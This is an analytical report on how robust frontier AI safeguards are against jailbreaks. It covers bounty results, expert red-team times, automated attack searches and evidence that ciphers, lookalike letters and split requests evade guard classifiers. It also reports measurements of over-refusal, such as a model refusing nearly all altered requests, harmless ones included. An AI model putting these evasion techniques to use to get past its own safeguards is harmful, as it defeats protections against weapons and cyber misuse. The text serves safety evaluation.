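One of the four winners had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and rework the attack for some of the other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal. On the third day, Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

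It is tempting to conclude that the classifiers became breakable once Anthropic made them usable. The hours don't support that much. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At the same rate, a search of 4,720 hours, which is the mean estimate for the first bounty, would still have a fair chance of finding none:

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

The prototype may well have been stronger, since it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, but luck alone would produce the same result 28% of the time, which is too often to conclude that it was.

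Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted the weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against whatever the users of those accounts had found.

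### Four designs and their counts

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) ran an invitation-only round with up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that round ended, it moved the participants on to the new Claude Opus 4. The results probably went into the comparison that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, which covers guarded versions of both models. It has bounty results for four designs:

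- **Separate classifiers.** This follows Anthropic's first system, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got through by splitting requests up or disguising the replies.
- **Exchange classifier.** The team used its ordinary input classifier as an exchange classifier, with no special training.
- **Two-stage cascade.** A classifier about a third of the size reads everything and passes roughly 10% of traffic to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only costs a second look, so the team could set it to be very sensitive.
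- **Probe and exchange classifier.** This is the system that Anthropic trialled on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the activation probe as the first stage.

The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that answered at least six of eight questions. The ranges are calculated from the published counts.

| Design | Guarded model | High-risk bypasses | Queries | Bypasses per thousand queries | 95% range |
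|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the ranges all overlap. The last one is especially wide because it comes from a single bypass. Its limits are the expected numbers of bypasses, $\mu$, at which a result as high as one, or as low as one, would happen only 2.5% of the time:

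$$1-e^{-\mu_{\text{low}}}=0.025, \qquad e^{-\mu_{\text{high}}}(1+\mu_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

The solutions are 0.025 and 5.57 bypasses. Dividing them by 198 thousand queries gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 bypasses per thousand queries, which includes the old system's rate of 0.019.

Comparing the oldest and newest systems directly gives much the same answer. Participants found 14 bypasses across the two. If both systems were equally easy to break, so that bypasses were spread in proportion to queries, the newest would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer designs, which all read the prompt and reply together. They had eight bypasses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour about 4.5% of the time. So the bounties give decent evidence that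 reading the prompt and reply together helps, but almost none about which of the newer designs is best.

The measured rate hardly changed with the cascade, which is a little surprising. An attack that looks innocent to the small classifier never reaches the larger one, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. The cascade should therefore be somewhat less robust than sending everything to the larger classifier. However, the team had also upgraded the larger classifier in the meantime, and with counts of two and five, a moderate loss of robustness could easily go unnoticed.

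### What the denominator leaves out

None of these ranges accounts for differences in the effort behind each query. For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced limited credits with free access. Users with free access have less reason to think before sending a query, and additional careless queries lower the bypass rate without making the system safer. The team also counted queries only from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for free use of Claude. This is sensible, but it would also exclude a very careful attacker who rarely set off the classifiers.

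Other changes should have made bypasses easier to find. In the later rounds, participants got sample questions with the rubrics for grading them, the top reward rose to $35,000, and more of the money went to attacks that answered most of the questions. The team also replaced four of the eight questions. The guarded model and its trained refusals changed too, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness. The overall effect of all these changes on the comparison is unknown.

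The times that successful participants reported are even harder to interpret. Four of the 13 bypasses of the separate classifiers were universal jailbreaks, meaning they got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. High-risk bypasses of the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only bypass of the probe system took 30.

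Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time for any of the four systems, meaning that somebody broke each of the others faster. But the minimum tends to fall as more people succeed. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take a little over two hours on average, compared with 30 hours for a single discovery.

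Discovery times also leave out everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system, and the only one who got through reported spending 30 hours. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a company worried about the most talented attacker, but the total is a better guide for a typical attacker deciding whether to start.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the probe system. By the earlier formula, 1,736 hours without a find rule out a rate higher than about one per 580 hours, which is a weaker limit than the first bounty gave for the prototype. A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade without finding an attack that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside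 the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's programmes have similar prizes but have produced much less public evidence. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 with ten biology and chemistry questions for ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed within weeks and also had ten questions. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer them all and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five.

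A winning prompt for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, so an attacker had to overcome the model's refusal and avoid detection by the classifiers. Having five questions instead of ten made the GPT-5.5 challenge easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer would get all ten 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. A win against GPT-5.5 would therefore be weaker evidence that the jailbreak was universal, but a failure to win would be slightly stronger evidence that the defences worked.

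It is unclear whether anyone won. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It didn't say how many participants, attempts or successful jailbreaks there had been. The higher reward might mean that nobody had claimed the old one, or that OpenAI wanted better attackers for a more capable model. Participants can't say either, because a non-disclosure agreement covers their prompts, the replies and anything they find. For now, we can't tell from these bounties how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

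OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which does cover agents. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the programme accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent, for example through a web page. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private campaigns. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify, so one that worked on one try in ten would be excluded even if an attacker could easily repeat it.

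### A bounty for agent tasks

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from questions and answers about weapons. Sharma and colleagues list as a limitation that their study used a chatbot and preset questions, and say the classifiers might do better or worse elsewhere. A bounty on an agent product can have the same limitation. Cyber Security News reported that the GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, a product for coding agents, but the task was still to get five questions answered. An agent breaking into a network produces dozens of commands, many of which a system administrator might type on an ordinary day. A classifier that detects a recipe for a toxin may not recognise that sequence as an attack.

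Anthropic's main attempt to fill this gap is a bounty it runs with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the tasks, which include exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Participants worked inside the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could write the system prompt, add tools and call other companies' models, as long as Claude did the key intellectual work.

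By 5 June 2026, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks had each worked on a single task. Both tasks were simpler ones that also have defensive uses, and each attack needed task-specific reframing or extra code. A smaller private contest had received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

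These results are good for the safeguards but support only modest claims. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak rules out a rate above about one per 330 hours. The private contest adds little evidence, because if a submission is comparable to a query in the CBRN bounties, even the old separate classifiers would have had about a 96% chance of withstanding 2,000 submissions.

Anthropic lists several more reasons for caution. Participants had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind the conversation after a classifier blocked them and try a different next step. An attacker with an ordinary API account and some programming skill can do both. The public contest also targeted Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The text classifier was the same, but each model needs its own probe, and the two models may differ in what they refuse.

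### Who takes part, and for how much

Bounty programmes pay little per hour on average. The first programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. On the probe system, the average would have been about $20 an hour even if the one high-risk bypass had earned the maximum of $35,000. Most participants earn nothing, and someone with the skills to win can usually find steadier work.

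About 15,000 security specialists use the Arena, the platform where Gray Swan holds its contests, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. One of them, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch models fail. People like him can be very good at this, but they work in their spare time, while a criminal group or an intelligence agency could pay a specialist to work on one system for months.

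A bounty that pays only for success becomes a worse measure of a system as the system improves, because people stop trying for a prize that nobody wins. In the private Fable 5 contest, success was so rare that Anthropic decided to continue with hourly pay, partly to keep participants interested.

Vetting and secrecy further limit who takes part. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), its permanent programme, pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological questions and is open only to accepted applicants. Participants may say publicly that they take part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. This rule puts off researchers who want to publish and leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own count, though there are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret. Anthropic also has sole discretion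 over which reports qualify.

Anthropic gives bounty participants free access to a copy of the guarded model for authorised attacks, so they can trigger the classifiers thousands of times. An ordinary customer who did that could expect an investigation or a ban. The bounties therefore probably understate how hard trial and error is for an amateur, but their low pay and limits on automation probably make them overstate how hard a bypass is for a well-funded professional.

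A bounty can be worth running even if it measures robustness poorly, because each report gives the developer something to fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a bounty among the model's protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with classifiers and ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks.

### What counts as a break

Different programmes can also reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to all customers for a time after its launch. 0DIN, a separate bounty programme for generative AI, attributes this partly to one researcher's published bypass and claims that it had already collected eleven others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company had still found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 by September.

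0DIN's total of eleven and Anthropic's zero can both be right. Anthropic published a draft severity scale when it brought Fable 5 back. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest grade on that scale, however reliably it works, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. We can't compare the two totals without knowing what each of the eleven allowed an attacker to do.

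The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is now trying to agree on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's draft, which gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. The draft covers cyberattacks, so the biology bounties, which supply most of the numbers, would still have no common standard.

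## How quickly do experts and automated searches get past both layers?

Professional testers with inside information get past the safeguards far more often than bounty hunters do. The best-known of these testers are the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several leading developers. The team includes specialists in attacking machine-learning systems, according to the Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025), and it reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies so that they can fix them. It usually attacks complete systems, so its times show how long it takes to get past refusals and classifiers together.

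### Expert hours in 2025

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The time needed to find one varied widely, even for biological misuse alone, where one jailbreak took 10 minutes and another took seven hours.

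Part of that difference arises because inventing a new attack takes longer than applying a public one. If somebody had published the seven-hour attack the next day, others might also have bypassed the second system in minutes until its developer fixed the weakness.

Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, gave approximate times for two other comparisons.

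| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Other harms and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and each figure probably depends on who did the work. But a 30-fold difference within one model is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also evidence about which layer adds more protection, because the weights are the same in both cases. The UK AI Security Institute points out that extra monitoring models may cover only one category of harm, leaving the others much less protected. If the other categories were guarded almost entirely by trained refusals, then beating refusals alone took roughly 10 minutes, and the classifiers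 for biology added hours. But we can't attribute the whole difference to classifiers, because developers also did extra refusal training for biology.

More capable models were not much harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to targeted investment in classifiers and robustness training. He has not seen the main source of progress become models clever enough to understand that they are being tricked, as people in the field had once hoped.

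In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports running several hundred thousand prompts from an automated toolkit against a selection of models. It then estimated how many dollars an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a strategy that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can choose whichever capable one costs the least to bypass.

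### Cybersecurity in 2026

The six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 matters more for agents than the biology results. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the Institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that got forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agent settings. OpenAI's argument that long tasks protect the defender is much weaker when one jailbreak keeps working from turn to turn.

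OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The testers couldn't check the final setup because the version OpenAI gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the six hours apply to an earlier configuration than the one released.

Six hours is little time compared with the work the model can do. In the Institute's separate capability tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to it, so a real company would be harder to break into. But an attacker spends the six hours only once and can then run the agent many times.

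For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers and made its cybersecurity safeguards much stricter. It estimates that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Over several rounds, the Institute then reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the agent complete long tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks.

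OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the Institute expects more testing to reveal similar ones. The repeated failures are more worrying than a single jailbreak would be, because if OpenAI's fixes had removed a whole class of weakness, the testers should eventually have finished a round without finding a jailbreak.

The experts still took hours rather than weeks, even with ten times as much activity blocked. But "within hours" is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. The attackers may also have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a stronger system could still be broken in the same number of hours.

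Cybersecurity is also harder to police than biological weapons, because so much legitimate work looks like an attack. In OpenAI's own test on difficult cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. Not all of these cases were jailbreaks, but the higher miss rate for cybersecurity still gives attackers more openings.

### What inside information is worth

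The Institute tested GPT-5.6 with extensive grey-box access. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels live and read the safety monitor's reasoning to learn why it had flagged an attack. They also had the exact wording of the policy, whereas an outsider has to guess where the boundary is from what gets through.

In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute even more access, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off certain mitigations and account enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately.

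A made-up example gives an idea of how much such feedback could save. Suppose one idea in 100 gets past the refusals, one in 100 gets past the classifiers, and the two chances are independent. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about 10,000 tries on average, because

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 10{,}000$$

An attacker who sees each layer's verdict can search separately for a way past each one, which takes about 100 tries per layer. If the two methods still work when combined, seeing the verdicts cuts the search from 10,000 tries to 200, a factor of 50. The real saving is probably smaller, because a method that gets past one layer may interfere with the method for the other, and attackers who can't see the verdicts still get some feedback. A refusal in the model's own words usually looks different from a reply that stops halfway.

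A lone outsider would therefore probably need more time than the Institute did, even with the same skills. A less skilled outsider would need longer still.

Outsiders have advantages of their own, though. There are many more of them, they have no deadline, and only one has to succeed if they share what they find. Suppose an outsider needs 20 times as long as the Institute did on GPT-5.5, or 120 hours on average, and that finds arrive at a constant rate. If 100 people each spend ten hours on the problem, the chance that none of them succeeds is

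$$e^{-1000/120} \approx 0.0002$$

A weakness that would take one person three weeks of full-time work could take members of a large community an evening or two each. Anthropic's public cybersecurity contest is some evidence that this estimate is too favorable to attackers, since about 1,000 hours of work there produced no universal jailbreak. The contest tested another company's system and limited automation, so we can't use it to determine the multiplier for OpenAI's models, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume a factor as low as 20.

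Sharing a jailbreak publicly also helps the provider, which can then start blocking it. A criminal group that keeps its jailbreak private may be able to use it for longer, but it has to find the jailbreak itself or pay somebody who has.

### Automated search and hired teams

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used 700,000 GPU-hours, or 80 years on a single A100-equivalent processor. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, many times what the bounties with published totals paid out. OpenAI combined several search methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes. The best universal jailbreak it found solved 10% of a benchmark's hacking tasks with all the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

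The Institute's experts still found other universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI had already fixed what its 700,000 GPU-hour search found, so the experts could succeed only with what was left, and the results don't show that people are better at finding jailbreaks than the search. But the search clearly missed some. Skilled people probably find different kinds of weakness, and their own tools are improving too. In February 2026, the Institute reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

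OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations to test GPT-5.6. They started on 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month, using both human and automated attacks. Several had tested earlier OpenAI models and could reuse what they knew about the safeguards. Like the Institute, they had grey-box access. OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch, but the Institute's results are a good reason to expect that other attacks exist.

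The expert tests of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards are unusual because OpenAI reported which layer failed. Sustained jailbreaking could get past the model's refusals, but the safety monitor identified the relevant high-priority attacks. The final system blocked all the serious biology jailbreaks OpenAI had verified. This fits the earlier comparison between biology and other harms, where the dedicated defences seemed to account for much of the attacker's time. The final system's result is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the retest used jailbreaks OpenAI already knew.

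### Better results for Astra, with fewer outside checks

GPT-6 Astra did better in September 2026. OpenAI replayed previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced an exploit that counted. Four private red-teaming organisations, again with grey-box access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

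To meet those criteria, an attack had to get the model to do something the policy forbids while preserving its ability to do the work, which the testers measured on ExploitBench for cybersecurity. A jailbreak that got useful advice but no working exploit might not count. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. Its internal attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies, while the outside teams got feedback on which stage had blocked an attempt. The results may differ partly because of this difference in access, or because the outside teams had to meet stricter criteria.

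Some harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using requests it thought a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six got an answer, although SecureBio's idea of what to refuse may be stricter than OpenAI's policy. The system also refused more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

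The red-teaming section of Astra's system card describes no round of safeguard testing by the Institute. The Institute published a test of Astra in late September, but it examined whether the model carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, not whether a user can jailbreak it. The evidence that Astra resists experts better than GPT-5.6 therefore comes from OpenAI and companies working with it. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The Institute broke that design in every round of testing, although OpenAI has since fixed the reported jailbreaks and strengthened the new models' refusals.

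Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the Institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5.1 is a restricted version of the model underlying Claude Fable 5.1. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic gave government testers early safeguards and classifier data. The Institute can still find problems after a release, but customers may already be using the system by then.

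### What repeated probing does to an account

Outside authorised testing, failed attempts also count against the attacker's account. When an account passes a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring systems, the company may review it automatically and sometimes manually. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can count against a user even if no single request would justify a ban. OpenAI can then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend it.

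Astra makes this harder. When OpenAI applies the model's stricter refusal boundary to a risky account, it also gives its monitors more context. The model then refuses most cybersecurity work that has both defensive and harmful uses. A classifier alarm can therefore lead to stronger trained refusals later. The alarm also makes trial and error less informative, since an attack that fails on a flagged account might have worked on an unflagged one.

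How much account closures hinder an attacker depends on how easily they can get new accounts. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 blocked prompts and OpenAI closes each account after 20, so the attacker needs 50 accounts. At $4 each, the price one criminal paid for grey-market access to Claude, the accounts would cost only $200. The work of setting up accounts that don't look connected and the risk of leaving a trail would probably deter the attacker more than the money.

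Agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models create a further gap. A developer can attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the others. If the developer doesn't, an attacker's failed attempts are mixed in with the rest of the product's traffic. OpenAI admits that account enforcement is imprecise even with identifiers, because legitimate security researchers can trigger it. It offers them verified access programmes with more permissive safeguards.

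Account enforcement hinders searching for a jailbreak much more than using one. Once an attacker has a jailbreak that the classifiers don't detect, using it may add nothing to the account's record, unless a later review across conversations finds the pattern. Someone who buys that jailbreak can start with a clean account and skip the failed attempts.

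## Do encodings and disguised requests beat classifiers more easily than refusals?

An attack that the classifiers can't read adds nothing to an account's record, so attackers have good reason to disguise their requests. They can alter the text by swapping characters or writing in a cipher. They can keep the text readable but scatter the harmful content in pieces or give it innocent names. Or they can split a harmful job into subtasks that each look like ordinary work. Altered text seems to defeat small classifiers more easily than it does refusals. For the other disguises, the answer depends largely on how much of the conversation a classifier reads.

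### Ciphers and altered characters

A classifier has to read a text before it can judge it. Providers run classifiers on huge amounts of traffic, so they keep them small, and small models generally decode fewer ciphers than large ones. Let $M$ be the set of disguises that the main model can decode, $C$ the set that the classifier can decode and recognise as harmful, and $R$ the set under which the model still refuses. An attack gets past both layers only if its disguise belongs to

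$$M \setminus (C \cup R)$$

A cipher that the main model can't read is useless to the attacker, because the model can't answer the question. A cipher that the model can read but the classifier can't will get past the classifier, so only the model's trained refusal can stop the request. When a provider upgrades the main model and keeps the old classifier, the model can read more ciphers than before, but the classifier can't. Wei and colleagues warned about this mismatch.

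$M$ is already large for many models. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) scrambled the letters of nearly every word in a text, or added several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. Many language models still did notably well on text that a person could barely read. Weaker models have some protection because they can't read some encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models tested could decode one very simple cipher, and that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read a standard text encoding either.

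Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open guard models in *TRACE*. These are classifiers that any developer can download and put in a harness. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, ten kinds of attack, and replies from four small models, two of which are versions without refusals. Enciphered prompts lowered the guards' performance more than any other attack did. The table gives F1 scores for two of the best guards. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

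| Guard model | Text it judged | F1, all prompts | F1, enciphered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Model's reasoning | 84% | 39% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final reply | 86% | 35% |
| PolyGuard-8B | Model's reasoning | 83% | 15% |
| PolyGuard-8B | Final reply | 84% | 30% |

These drops may overstate how much worse the guards became at detecting harm, because F1 also falls when harmful cases become rarer. Across the whole benchmark, 45% of final replies were harmful, and YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of them and falsely flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. If only 4.5% of the replies to enciphered prompts were harmful, a guard with the same error rates would have an F1 of about 36%. The small models that wrote the replies may well have failed to decode many of the prompts, which would have made harmful replies rarer.

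The share of harmful prompts caught doesn't have this problem. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small guard caught all 100 harmful prompts in a standard encoding when software decoded them first, and 7 when it didn't. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which encoded prompts got past production guards that couldn't decode them.

Decoding all input before a guard checks it only works for encodings the developer anticipated, and it can backfire. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested guards with and without a decoding step. Removing the step raised attack success from 71% to 82% against one guard but lowered it from 78% to 58% against Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard caught more of the encoded attacks, which looked like code, than of the ordinary prose the decoder produced.

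A harness can also detect encoded text without decoding it, because tokenizers split encoded text into more and shorter tokens than common words. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports over 99% accuracy from counting characters per token, with a cut-off between 2.7 and 2.9 depending on the model. The check adds almost no computation because the text has to go through the tokenizer anyway. But a coding agent handles a lot of legitimate text that splits the same way, such as keys and compressed data, so it would be better to inspect flagged text more closely than to block it.

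### How refusals cope with altered text

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then sent the same requests with letters replaced by lookalikes, inside a template that told the model about the encoding. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Altered, harmful | Altered, harmless |
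|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Refusals held up very well on the harmful requests, but Llama refused 99% of all requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A test that sends only harmful requests, as most do, would rate Llama as the safest of the four models. The team also tested the template with ordinary text inside and found that, on two of the models, the template itself caused the loss, not the altered letters.

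Both models refused much less often when the requests used a different alphabet of styled letters. Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests, down from 95% in plain text, and Llama refused 59%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how useful the other answers were, so we can't conclude that over half the attacks on Tülu succeeded. But the results show that refusal training carries over much better to one disguise than to another, and an attacker can try both.

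More training improved refusals about equally in plain text and under the altered letters. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three stages of a published training recipe. In plain text, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points. Under the altered letters, the gap grew from 20 to 46 points, still about 35 points smaller than in plain text.

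Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, got a result that looks far worse for refusals. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and no classifiers. Plain harmful requests got a harmful or partly harmful answer 7.7% of the time, and requests disguised with methods such as ciphers, altered spelling and foreign languages got one 62.3% of the time. However, the judge model, Phi-4, rated only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests as fully harmful. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models under test, and a preliminary check by a non-expert human found much less harm. The 62.3% probably reflects models half-answering garbled questions more than it reflects usable instructions.

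People can disguise risky text without meaning to. Many write Bangla in Latin letters, and *BanglaShield* (2026) found that this makes language models acting as classifiers miss risk and makes the models' own responses less appropriate. When each model screened its own prompts, harmful compliance fell by only about five percentage points, to roughly 30%. A filter as capable as the model therefore doesn't prevent most harmful compliance if it misjudges the same text.

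### Why a weaker filter can't be complete

Better training could presumably improve all these small guards, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that it can't make them catch every harmful prompt. They prove that models exist for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

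Their proof hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A language model that writes text makes random choices among plausible next words. In the proof, an encrypted message takes the place of the random numbers behind those choices. A good encryption looks random, so the prompt reads like any other. Someone who knows the text generator can work back to the encrypted message, but still needs the key, and the key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. This is a calculation that takes a known amount of work:

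$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$, $r$ is a random number, and $t$ sets the difficulty. Cryptographers assume that anyone without the primes has to square $r$, square the result, and so on, $t$ times in a row, and that extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $n$ has 2,048 binary digits and $t$ is one billion, the shortcut takes roughly 3,000 multiplications instead of a billion. The model in the proof has time for the billion steps, so it recovers the request and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

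The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while in use, that it must let innocent prompts through, and that those prompts are varied enough to hide a message in. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions, in which the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public one. In these versions, the attack defeats even filters that run for longer than the model, provided they can't break the encryption, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

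This shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, since it has to check its prompts for hidden messages and spend a long time unlocking them. Commercial models aren't trained to do this. The researchers argue that security flaws in other fields also looked contrived until somebody used them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency.

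Several real safeguards also fall outside the main theorem. A probe reads the model's activations, which the theorem rules out. An exchange classifier can still flag a request after the reply begins. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But in that proof, the harmful text looks safe, and only an oracle that neither the model nor the filter can access recognises the harm. A business plan whose damage nobody foresees might be an example. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful outputs are easy to recognise.

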